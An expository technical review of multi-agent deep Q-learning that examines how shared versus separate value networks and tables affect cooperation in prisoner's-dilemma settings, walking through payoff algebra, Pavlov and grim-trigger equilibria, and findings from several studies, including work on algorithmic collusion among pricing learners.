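# Shared and separate value networks in multi-agent deep Q-learning, and their effect on cooperation in social dilemmas

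## Value networks, sharing and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. An agent is a program that observes something, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep Q-learning, one of the standard methods, a neural network estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Anyone who trains many agents this way has to choose between one network for the whole population, one for each agent, or one for each group of agents.

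When all the agents are on one team, the choice between shared and separate value networks mainly affects speed and the use of computing resources. The choice is harder to reason about when their interests conflict, as in a social dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. An agent that shares its network with its opponents is in effect playing against copies of itself, and it is not obvious in advance whether that helps cooperation, harms it or makes no difference.

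### The dilemma and its payoffs

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs have conventional letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the "temptation") for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who trained 900 agents on a lattice, fix R at 1 and P at 0 and describe the rest with two numbers. D_r is what exploitation costs the victim, so S = −D_r. D_g is what the exploiter gains over mutual cooperation, so T = 1 + D_g. With D_r = D_g = 0.25, a player's own payoffs are:

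| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −0.25 |
| Defect | 1.25 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1.25 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.25 against a defector. The gain is 0.25 either way, so a player who considers only the present round should defect. Two such players each earn 0, when they could have earned 1 each by cooperating.

Because the two numbers are equal, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating always loses 0.25 and raises the other player's payoff by 1.25, whatever the other player does. If a player cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the player's expected payoff is 1.25q − 0.25p. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, use the same one-number version and add the condition 2R > T + S, which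 stops players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. The condition holds here because 2R is 2 and T + S is 1.

(Weng and Lee describe the square in which D_r and D_g both run from 0 to 1 as covering all two-player social dilemmas, with stag-hunt-like games on one side and chicken-like games on the other. That is loose. A true stag hunt needs a negative D_g and a true game of chicken a negative D_r; with both positive, the game is always a prisoner's dilemma. Their experiments keep the two equal, so nothing much hangs on it.)

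Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the learner first defects, then always defects. Defecting now earns 1.25 and then nothing. Cooperating throughout earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this one's. Cooperating earns more when γ exceeds 0.2, and Weng and Lee use 0.99. A purely selfish learner can therefore have good reason to cooperate, if its opponents respond to its moves and it learns that they do.

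### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, define it as the expected value of the next reward, plus γ times the one after, and so on. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every move. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, finds itself in state s′, and applies this rule:

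Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracketed term is the target, which is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the new state, discounted by γ. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the target. For example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, suppose an agent values defection at 2 in its current state. If it defects against a cooperator, earns 1.25, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 1, the target is 1.25 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.15, and the new value of defection is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.15 = 2.015. Other players' behaviour affects the update only through the reward r and the new state s′.

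A table can hold all the values when there are few states, but when there are many, a network has to generalise from visited states to unvisited ones. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced deep Q-learning, which achieved the best results of its day on six of seven video games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the better-known 2015 version beat human-level scores on 29 of 49 games, using the same architecture and settings for every game.

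A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a; θ) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a frozen copy that the program refreshes only occasionally (every 2,000 steps in Weng and Lee's experiment). Without this copy, every update to θ would also move the target. The program also stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so successive updates do not all come from one stretch of play and a single experience can be used several times.

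Many experiments, including Weng and Lee's, use Double DQN, a variant that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed. Standard DQN takes the maximum of several noisy value estimates, which favours estimates that happen to be too high. Double DQN removes much of this bias by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value.

An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it would never find out about the others. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Under softmax exploration, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. As the temperature falls, the choice goes from nearly random to nearly greedy.

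A small difference in Q-values affects softmax and epsilon-greedy action selection very differently. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.25, a softmax agent picks the better action 56% of the time at τ = 1 and 92% of the time at τ = 0.1. If they differ by only 0.01, it picks the better action about 52% of the time at τ = 0.1. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the better action 95% of the time in all these cases. Softmax agents that cooperate in about half their moves may therefore have learned almost equal values for the two actions.

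### An environment made of other learners

The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. Other learners break this assumption because their behavior changes as they learn, a problem called non-stationarity. In the game above, defecting against an opponent who cooperates nine times in ten earns an average of 1.125 a round. If the opponent learns to cooperate only one time in ten, defecting earns an average of 0.125, even though the game's payoffs haven't changed.

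Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a particular problem for deep Q-learning, because the replay buffer is full of games against opponents who have since changed how they play. Earlier researchers had kept the buffer short or dropped it. Foerster and colleagues instead tried two ways of keeping it. One gives old transitions less weight when the other agents are less likely to repeat their recorded moves. The other adds an input that indicates the age of the data. Both methods worked on a StarCraft combat task.

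Learners that ignore the problem often do well anyway, which is partly why people still use them. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) note that these learners have no theoretical guarantee of finding the best policy, and that earlier work reports good performance in some domains and bad in others.

When agents share a value network, each update to its weights changes every agent's Q-values at the same time. The environment is therefore still non-stationary for each agent, because the other agents change as it learns.

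### One network, ten or nine hundred

With a shared network, all agents compute their Q-values with one set of weights, which is trained on all their transitions. With grouped networks, each group has its own set of weights, trained on its members' transitions. With separate networks, each agent has its own weights, trained only on its own experience. In all three designs, each agent acts on its own observation, so two agents with the same weights can behave differently if they see different things.

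Weng and Lee used 900 agents, 95,000 training steps, a buffer of 90,000 transitions and batches of 256. They ran the shared design and one with ten groups. The row for separate networks is for comparison.

| Design | Networks | Agents feeding each network | New transitions per network per step | Transitions per network in training | Steps that a full buffer spans | Different agents in a typical batch |
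|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 900 | 900 | 85.5 million | 100 | about 223 |
| Grouped | 10 | 90 | 90 | 8.55 million | 1,000 | about 85 |
| Separate | 900 | 1 | 1 | 95,000 | 90,000 | 1 |

The buffer column assumes that each network keeps a store of the full size. If so, splitting one network into ten reduces the mixing of agents, but it also gives each network a tenth of the fresh experience and trains it on moves up to ten times older, which matters given what Foerster and colleagues found about stale data. Any difference between shared and grouped networks could therefore come from the amount and age of the data as well as from the mixing.

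Researchers' names for these designs are unreliable. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the "independent" agents all use one Double DQN and one buffer, and the network takes an identifier for the acting agent as an extra input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call full sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. Both labels are partly right, because the agents act independently but do not learn independently. The number of sets of weights is a better guide to what an experiment tested than the name of the design.

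### Why designers share

The main reason to share a network is that it gets more data. If a hundred agents face the same kind of problem, a shared network can learn from a hundred experiences per step. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares the same algorithm with and without sharing on ten StarCraft battle maps, with six runs each. Sharing did better on all ten. On an easy map, the median win rate was 100% with sharing and 99.1% without; on two of the harder maps, it was 90.6% against 13.0% and 88.3% against 11.4%. But the units in those battles fight on the same side, and none of them gains by letting the others down, as an agent in a social dilemma can. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for Q-learning. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026),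 a theoretical analysis, attributes the saving to a smaller class of policies to search, and finds that it changes the amount of experience needed only by a constant factor.

Sharing also saves memory. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system with five agents that all run on one large language model. Training five separate models with billions of weights each would have been impractical, whereas with sharing, storage does not grow with the number of agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) credit sharing with making training times tractable, but warn that indiscriminate sharing can harm learning.

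These considerations apply only weakly to the lattice experiment. Each agent there sees five binary digits, the last moves of its four neighbours and its own, which makes 32 possible states and 64 Q-values, few enough to store in a table. The network has 96 hidden units and, by a simple count, 770 weights. The 900 separate copies would therefore have 693,000 weights in total, less than half as many as the single network that van Hasselt and colleagues trained on each Atari game. An agent learning alone would also have almost 1,500 transitions for each Q-value if its visits were spread evenly. Sharing is therefore something to study in this experiment rather than a requirement of the task.

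### Where the comparison began

Terry and colleagues trace full sharing to Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and the deep-network version to work from 2017. Tan put Q-learning hunters on a small grid with randomly moving prey. A hunter received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for each move that didn't end in one. Tan compared hunters that learned alone with hunters that shared what they sensed, their past episodes, or their learned policies.

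The policy experiments were precursors of today's shared networks. In the simplest one, two hunters used and updated the same table, which doubled the number of updates per step. In another, they kept separate tables and averaged them at intervals. In a third, a hunter that caught its prey passed the whole episode to its partner, which replayed it to update its own table. All of these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, and all ended at the same level of performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one way of sharing beat another, except that episodes from an expert hunter, which always took the shortest path to the prey, helped most.

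Sharing sensations gave mixed results. Reports from a second hunter acting as a scout helped when they were relevant and sufficient, but with the shortest field of view they slowed learning, because the scout could not stay with the prey long enough to be useful. The clearest gain in final performance came in a different task, where catching a prey took two hunters. Hunters that could see their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to learn about, but eventually performed much better than those that could not.

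In Tan's 1993 experiments, sharing a table made learning faster but did not change where it ended. This result may not carry over to social dilemmas. Tan's "cooperative" agents are agents that exchange information, and the hunting tasks contain no dilemma, because a hunter has no reason to exploit its partner. The hunters all have one good policy to find, and sharing helps them find it sooner. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning can settle in more than one place, so anything that changes the course of learning might also change where it settles.

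Nunes and Oliveira raised a related concern when reviewing this work in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*. Agents that exchange everything amount to a single learner, and may all explore the same behaviours instead of trying different ones.

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and Atif (2026) returned to a hunting task of this type. They tested another form of centralisation, in which two agents with five moves each learn one table over their 25 joint actions. These predators coordinated no better than independent ones. People confuse joint tables with shared networks, but they scale differently. A joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents (900 agents with two moves each would need 2⁹⁰⁰ columns), whereas a shared network still outputs two numbers for one agent at a time.

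### Sharing weights without sharing rewards

Sharing weights does not guarantee that agents end up with the same interests. Training may therefore not find cooperation, even though one set of weights decides for the whole population and cooperation is best for that population. The reason is a detail of the update that is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods.

A policy-gradient learner raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that follows. For a team with one policy, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) writes the update as a sum over agents, and in each term the log-probability of an agent's action is multiplied by that same agent's return. Apply this to the one-round game with D_r = D_g = 0.25. Player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, so their expected payoffs are

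J₁ = 1.25q − 0.25p and J₂ = 1.25p − 0.25q.

The pooled update adds up the effect of each player's own move on that player's own payoff: −0.25 for player 1 and −0.25 for player 2, or −0.5 in total. It pushes towards defection. But the two players share their weights, so p and q are really the same number, and their joint payoff J₁ + J₂ equals 2p. Its slope is +2. The missing 2.5 is the effect of player 1's move on player 2's payoff, 1.25, plus the same in reverse. Pooled training leaves both terms out. (In an actual policy, p depends on the weights through a softmax. With a single adjustable weight, that multiplies every slope by the same positive factor and leaves the signs alone.)

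Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*. On average, the pooled update is the same as picking an agent at random and improving its own reward while the others keep the current policy. All agents then adopt the new policy, and the process repeats. They also show that, under a condition they call extended transitivity, this process leads to a symmetric Nash equilibrium (a shared policy that no agent gains by abandoning alone), or as near to one as the step size allows. The one-round game above satisfies the condition, and its only symmetric Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

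A designer has to change the rewards to bring the missing terms back. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) compares the gradient that multiplies an agent's log-probability by its own return with the one that multiplies it by the sum of everyone's returns. Mixtures between the two are also possible. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), some agents receive their own reward plus η times the rewards of all the others, which raised the group's total reward in two gridworld dilemmas. In the small game here, a player's slope becomes −0.25 + 1.25η, which is positive when η exceeds 0.2, whether the players have one network or two. Atif and Atif's design includes such agents, with separate tables and a common team reward.

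The proof by Vadori and colleagues covers policy gradients and does not extend to Q-learning from a replay buffer. Suppose that half the buffer dates from a period when everyone cooperated 90% of the time, and half from a period when everyone cooperated 10% of the time. Most of the recorded acts of cooperation come from the first period, so the partner also cooperated in 82% of them, and their average reward was 0.775. Most of the defections come from the second period, and their average reward was 0.225. A learner that cannot tell the periods apart will rate cooperation higher, even though defecting earned 0.25 more in both. Separate learners can make the same mistake if their policies happen to change together, but agents with a shared network change together automatically. Sharing a network could therefore raise or lower cooperation through the data it produces, without making any agent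 value another's reward.

### Three things that "group size" can mean

Population size is the number of agents in the experiment. Sharing-group size is the number of agents that share one network. Game size is the number of agents whose moves jointly set the payoffs in a single game. On Weng and Lee's lattice, the population is 900 and the sharing group is 900 or 90, but the game size is two because each agent plays four separate two-player games with its neighbours and receives the average payoff.

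Of the three sizes, only game size can change the incentives. In a public goods game, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the standard dilemma for many players, each of n players may pay into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally. A player who pays in 1 gets r/n of it back. With r = 3 and two players, that is 1.5, so paying in is profitable even for a selfish player. With r = 3 and five players, it is 0.6, so paying in loses the player 0.4. Cooperation could therefore be lower in the five-player game even if nothing about learning had changed. Splitting the 900 lattice agents into ten groups, by contrast, changes no payoffs. If an experimenter goes from two agents to five in a public goods game, with one network for everybody, all three sizes change at once, and the experimenter can't tell which of them caused a drop in cooperation.

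## One value table shared by both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest case of value sharing, two players choose all their moves from one table of Q-values. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that such players can start out always defecting and end up cooperating, even though the table is updated using only a player's own reward. The motive for the study was economic. When pricing algorithms cooperate with each other, customers pay more, which economists call collusion.

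Both players use the table to choose their moves, but the algorithm updates it with only the first player's moves and rewards. Since the game is symmetric, the second player's experience would change the values in the same way on average, so leaving it out mainly halves the data.

### Players without memory

Suppose first that the players remember nothing, so the table has only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Let e be the chance that a player takes the action with the lower value. (This is half of the ε used earlier, because a random move is the greedy one half the time.) With D_r = D_g = 0.25 and e = 10%, the average payoffs are:

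| Greedy action in the table | Chance that the partner cooperates | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 90% | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| Defect | 10% | −0.125 | 0.125 |

Defection earns 0.25 more in both rows, so only a ranking with defection first can last. If the table ranks cooperation first, occasional defections will raise its value for defection above its value for cooperation.

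Without exploration, the two players always make the same move because they use the same table, so the only possible rewards are 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If they start by defecting, the value of defection falls towards 0. As long as the initial value of cooperation was above 0, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and from then on the players cooperate and earn 1 every round. The learner never discovers that it could exploit its partner, because the two players never make different moves.

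*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) produces this matched-actions effect deliberately, without a shared table. Each agent has its own table with random starting values. After every round, it receives one extra bit indicating whether all agents chose the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. Each agent therefore learns a one-player problem whose actions are "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects", so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies. All the tables converge to the same values, and the greedy policy is the one each agent would most like everybody to follow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners with separate tables defect. Matched experience can therefore produce cooperation whether or not the agents share a table. However, an agent that doesn't follow the learning rule can exploit those that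 do.

With exploration, the two players' moves no longer always match. At e = 10%, they differ in 18% of rounds, and the table starts to reflect the payoff from exploitation. Cooperation need not disappear, because the two values change at different speeds. While cooperation is the greedy action, the players rarely defect, so the value of defection rises slowly until it exceeds the value of cooperation. Both players then defect nine times in ten, the payoff drops, and the value of defection falls within a few rounds. The value of cooperation has barely changed in the meantime because the players have rarely cooperated, so cooperation becomes the greedy action again.

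The pair can stay near this tie indefinitely. For very small learning rates, the average updates imply that the share v of cooperative moves at the tie is the larger solution of v(1 − v) = 1.25e(1 − e). At e = 10%, v is 87%, and cooperation is the greedy action about 96% of the time. The tie disappears when e exceeds about 28%. The pair can also settle into always defecting, and which outcome occurs depends on the starting values.

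Economists found the same phenomenon earlier in learners with separate tables. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) treats learning as a continuous flow and finds a critical exploration level above which the learners settle on a steady state. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes "spontaneous coupling" at moderate exploration levels, in which phases of cooperation alternate with phases of defection. Bertrand and colleagues regard this partial cooperation as an artefact of having no memory. A player without memory can't punish a partner for defecting, so nothing deters exploitation.

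### One round of memory

Bertrand and colleagues let each player see the previous round, which gives four states, written with the player's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. The table has eight entries, one for each combination of state and next move. When the first player sees CD, the second sees DC, so they look up different rows of the same table.

At a fixed point, every entry satisfies the Bellman equation

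Q(s, a) = E[ r(a, b) + γ max Q((a, b), a′) ]

where a is the player's move, b is the partner's, and the maximum is over the next move a′. Because b comes from the same table as a, several different tables can satisfy the equation. With little exploration, three symmetric policies do:

| Policy | After CC | After DD | After CD or DC | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | Yes |
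| Grim trigger | C | D | D | Yes |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | Yes |
| Lose-shift | D | C | D | No |

Neither tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, nor lose-shift is a fixed point, but the proof uses lose-shift as an intermediate step.

Grim trigger and Pavlov both sustain cooperation once it exists, but they differ in how they respond to an accidental defection. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating, because Pavlov cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Two grim-trigger players keep defecting after an accident until both happen to explore in the same round. Pavlov is therefore the only one of the three strategies that supports cooperation robustly when players explore.

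Pavlov is a fixed point only if the discount factor γ is high enough. A player who defects against a Pavlov partner gains T − R immediately, loses R − P in the next round while both defect, and returns to mutual cooperation in the round after that. Defecting therefore lowers the player's discounted return if γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With R = 1 and P = 0, this condition becomes γ > D_g, so a discount factor above 0.25 is enough in the game with D_g = 0.25.

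The always-defect strategy satisfies the Bellman equation for every discount factor, so showing that a Pavlov solution exists does not show that the learner will reach it.

### From always defect to Pavlov

The proof starts with the case of no exploration. Bertrand and colleagues set the payoffs with one number, g, which is 1.8 in most of their experiments. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 3.6, and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 3.8, and the exploited player gets 1.8. On the scale used here, D_r = D_g = 0.125, so the dilemma is half as strong as in the example above. The discount factor is 0.6.

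The pair starts in mutual defection (DD), with a table that ranks defection first in every state and holds "optimistic" values, set higher than experience would justify. For these payoffs, the value of cooperating after DD has to lie between 5 and 6.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation (CC) between 6.5 and 9. The value of defecting after DD has to be lower than that of cooperating after CC. A player gets 5 from mutual defection for ever and 9 from mutual cooperation for ever, while 6.5 is the value of defecting after CC for a pair that alternates between the two.

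To illustrate the three phases, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the values start at 6 for cooperating and 6.4 for defecting after DD, and at 7 for cooperating and 8 for defecting after CC.

In the first phase, both players defect every round, and only the value of defecting after DD changes, falling towards 5. After nine rounds it is 5.97, below the value of 6 for cooperating, so both players switch to cooperation in the same round and now follow lose-shift.

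In the second phase, the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. After DD both cooperate and earn 3.6. After CC both defect and earn 2, because the table still has a value of 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating. Each defection after CC moves the value of defecting there towards 6.5, and after seven defections it is 6.99, just below the value of cooperating. The value of cooperating after DD has by then risen from 6 to about 7.07, so the pair does not go back to constant defection.

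From then on, both players cooperate after either CC or DD. The value of cooperating after CC rises from 7 towards 9, and the ranking never changes again. The full switch from always defect to Pavlov takes 23 rounds.

Both switches result from optimistic initial values. The pair starts cooperating once the value of defecting falls below the value of cooperating, which the table still overestimates. Neither player has to learn first that cooperation is good. If the value of cooperating after DD had started at 4.5, the value of defecting would have levelled off above it and the pair would have defected forever.

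Two players that share one table, start from DD and never explore can only reach CC and DD, so they never receive the temptation payoff (3.8) or the sucker's payoff (1.8). The table also never updates its values for CD and DC. It ends up as Pavlov, which defects after a mismatch, only because those rows still favor defection, as they did at the start. Without exploration, this is the matched-actions effect again with memory added, and the learner hasn't learned that exploiting its partner would be punished.

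To get suitable starting values in practice, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training against a player who moves at random. With their payoffs, this gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, which ranks defection first and is still optimistic. These values break one of the proof's conditions, since 7.05 is above the limit of 6.5 for cooperating after DD. A run without exploration still reaches Pavlov from them, in nine rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. The conditions are therefore sufficient for cooperation, but not all of them are necessary.

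### Exploration

When the players explore, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates and receives the temptation payoff, so cooperation is no longer certain. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the exploration rate e and the learning rate α are both small enough, the pair still reaches a cooperative policy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof relies on non-greedy moves being rare and each round having a limited effect. Over T rounds, the chance that more than k of them contain a non-greedy move is at most 2ᵀ(2e)ᵏ⁺¹, and one round can change a Q-value by no more than α/(1 − γ) times the range of the payoffs. If few rounds contain a non-greedy move, the table therefore stays close to the path it would have followed without exploration.

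This theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its definition of a cooperative policy includes lose-shift, under which two players cooperate only every other round. It also shows that the pair will reach such a policy, but not how long they will keep it.

The simulations fill some of this gap. For each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, the experimenters ran the algorithm 100 times for 2,000 rounds from an optimistic start. Cooperation was very likely when both rates were small. With e = 0.01, the values followed almost the same path as without exploration. With e = 0.2, no run achieved cooperation. (Exploration also undoes cooperation among the 900 agents on Weng and Lee's lattice, though there it takes the softmax form.)

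Bertrand and colleagues explain the failure at 0.2 by saying that Pavlov is no longer a stable point there. Their own formula doesn't support this. When D_r and D_g have the same value D, the condition for Pavlov to remain a fixed point is

γ(1 − 2e)(1 − 2e(1 + D)) > D.

The right side is what a player gains now by defecting. On the left, 1 − 2e is how much the player's choice changes the chance that the two moves match, and the last factor is how much more the player earns in the next round if the moves match. With γ = 0.6 and D = 0.125, the condition holds until e reaches about 0.255. The last line of the paper's derivation contains an algebra error, so this limit comes from the line before it. In the 0.25 game with γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.22.

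At e = 0.2, Pavlov is still a fixed point, but only by a small margin. With the paper's payoffs, the action-value gap after CC or DD is 0.72 at e = 0.01 and 0.12 at e = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single unexpected defection by the partner lowers the value of cooperating by about 0.19, which is enough to reverse the ranking at e = 0.2. Exploration may also erode the optimistic starting values before the players learn to cooperate. Either way, cooperation can fail in practice well before exploration is high enough to remove the equilibrium.

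The tests also cover only mild dilemmas. In the appendix, g ranges from 1.75 to 1.9, which corresponds to a dilemma strength of about 0.17 down to 0.06, and cooperation arrives sooner when g is higher. Those runs have no exploration either, so the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited can't have affected them. Cooperation arrives sooner because the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection is bigger.

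### A network in place of the table

Bertrand and colleagues then replaced the table with a small deep Q-network with 32 hidden units. They could not set its starting values directly, so they first trained it against a random opponent, for 500 iterations according to the text and 600 according to the list of settings. It then played against itself while the exploration rate e fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The discount factor was 0.8, the replay buffer held a million transitions, and each batch contained 16,384.

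In the five runs shown, each of 10,000 iterations, the network went from always defect to Pavlov, but by a different route from the one in the proof. Cooperation appeared first after CD, where one player had just been exploited, then after DD and then after CC. The network went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000, which completed the Pavlov policy.

Changing one state's values in a table doesn't affect the other states' values, whereas a network uses the same weights for all four states. This might be why the order differs, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. The experiment is good evidence that a shared network can learn Pavlov in a mild two-player dilemma, but without a comparison arm in which each player had its own network, it can't show whether sharing was the reason.

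### Two tables instead of one

The authors call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis and crucial to both theorems. Because they share the table, both players switch from defecting to cooperating in the same round at the end of the first phase, and each earns 3.6. If they had separate tables with slightly different values, one would switch first. It would earn 1.8 for cooperating, while its partner would earn 3.8 for defecting and so have less reason to follow.

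That is a problem for the proof, but it might only delay the learners. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each player its own table. Their players also remembered one round and explored epsilon-greedily, but they used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Expected SARSA values the next state by averaging over the player's own policy, including its exploration, while Q-learning takes the maximum.

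Their first simulation started 1,000 pairs from random values, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.98 and a 1% chance of a random move (e = 0.5%). The temptation was 1.5 and the sucker's payoff −0.2, so the gain from exploiting, relative to the benefit of cooperation, was four times that in Bertrand and colleagues' main experiments. The pairs ended up cooperating almost always. Two Q-learning-like players can therefore cooperate without a shared table or a very mild dilemma.

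Barfuss and Meylahn then analysed the learning process to see where the cooperation came from. They first worked out when each policy is stable, and found the same three equilibria as in the shared case. In the 0.25 game, one of the two they studied, Pavlov is stable if the discount factor exceeds 0.25/(1 − ε)², where ε is the chance of a random move. The always-defect policy is stable for all parameter values.

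Next they had each player update its values from exact averages, so that only the starting values were random. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 250 random starts per setting, at most 40–50% of pairs ended in Pavlov, and only when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. In the extreme case, where each player jumps straight to the best response to its partner's current policy, pairs reach Pavlov from at most 4 of the 256 possible combinations of policies (1.6%).

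The final experiments restored the randomness. Players kept their policies fixed for a few thousand rounds, then updated from the averages of what they had observed. With 2,048 or 4,096 rounds per batch, a learning rate of 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the share of pairs playing Pavlov rose steadily to over 80%, about twice the figure without noise. For many other settings, the share came close to 100% after two million rounds, but with ε = 0.3 it stayed low.

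They hypothesize that noise repeatedly pushes pairs out of every policy, but out of Pavlov least often, and they leave a formal treatment for later. The numbers of pairs playing always defect and grim trigger each rose and then fell, while the number playing Pavlov kept growing.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, developed the idea for ordinary Q-learning with separate tables. With constant exploration, a pair of learners never settles permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, for small enough learning rates, play can always move again between any policies that are best responses to some opponent policy, including always defect and Pavlov. The sensible measure is therefore the share of time that a pair spends in each policy.

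To predict when cooperation dominates, Meylahn and Schäfer compare action-value gaps, since noise can reverse a small gap more easily. In the 0.25 game with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of a random move, the gap is 0.25 when both players always defect. When both play Pavlov, the smallest gap is about 0.72. Noise should therefore disrupt mutual defection more easily than mutual Pavlov. Meylahn and Schäfer used this comparison to derive a boundary between settings where cooperation dominates and those where it does not, and tested it against extensive simulations. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

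Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, also found Pavlov-like behaviour with two separate tables, but only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Otherwise, the players eventually settled on always defecting.

The clearest difference between the shared and separate cases may be how long players take to reach cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues' players, who shared a table, did so within 2,000 rounds. Barfuss and Meylahn's players, who had separate tables, took on the order of a million rounds when they updated after every round, and about 100,000 with batches. Coordination may explain part of this gap, since players who share a table always switch together, while players with separate tables do so only by chance. But the experiments also differ in starting values, discount factor, payoffs and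 learning rule, and the optimistic start alone could account for much of the shared table's speed. Neither group isolated the effect of sharing by running one algorithm from the same starting values with one table and with two.

### Cooperation that does not last

Separate tables matter more when the players have no memory. The tie between cooperating and defecting described above depends on both players switching at about the same time, and the values in two tables can diverge. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines this divergence. Earlier theory had assumed a vanishing learning rate, under which two players who start out alike can keep cycling between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With any positive learning rate, chance differences between the tables build up. The tables can stay nearly alike for a long time, but once the players fall into mutual defection, they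 have difficulty getting out. Sharing one table prevents these differences and so removes this particular cause of defection.

Softmax learners can also look cooperative for a very long time. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, simulated two memoryless players with separate value tables and softmax (Boltzmann) exploration at a constant temperature of 1. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting the other player, and 0 for being exploited. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.8.

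In one run, the players began by cooperating with probabilities of 90% and 70%. They soon settled into apparently stable mutual cooperation that lasted about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed. After a phase in which the players behaved differently from each other, their policies began to oscillate and never stopped. In another run, which started with cooperation probabilities near 50%, the oscillations began after about 70,000 rounds.

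The long cooperative phase came from a lack of data on defection. Under softmax, a player whose value for cooperating is far above its value for defecting almost never defects, so its value for defecting stays much too low and hardly ever changes. That value does rise, but the rise can take longer than most experiments last. Judged only by the players' behaviour, the phase would look like an equilibrium. Goll and colleagues recommend watching all the Q-values, since a slow drift in one of them may be the only sign that the phase is temporary.

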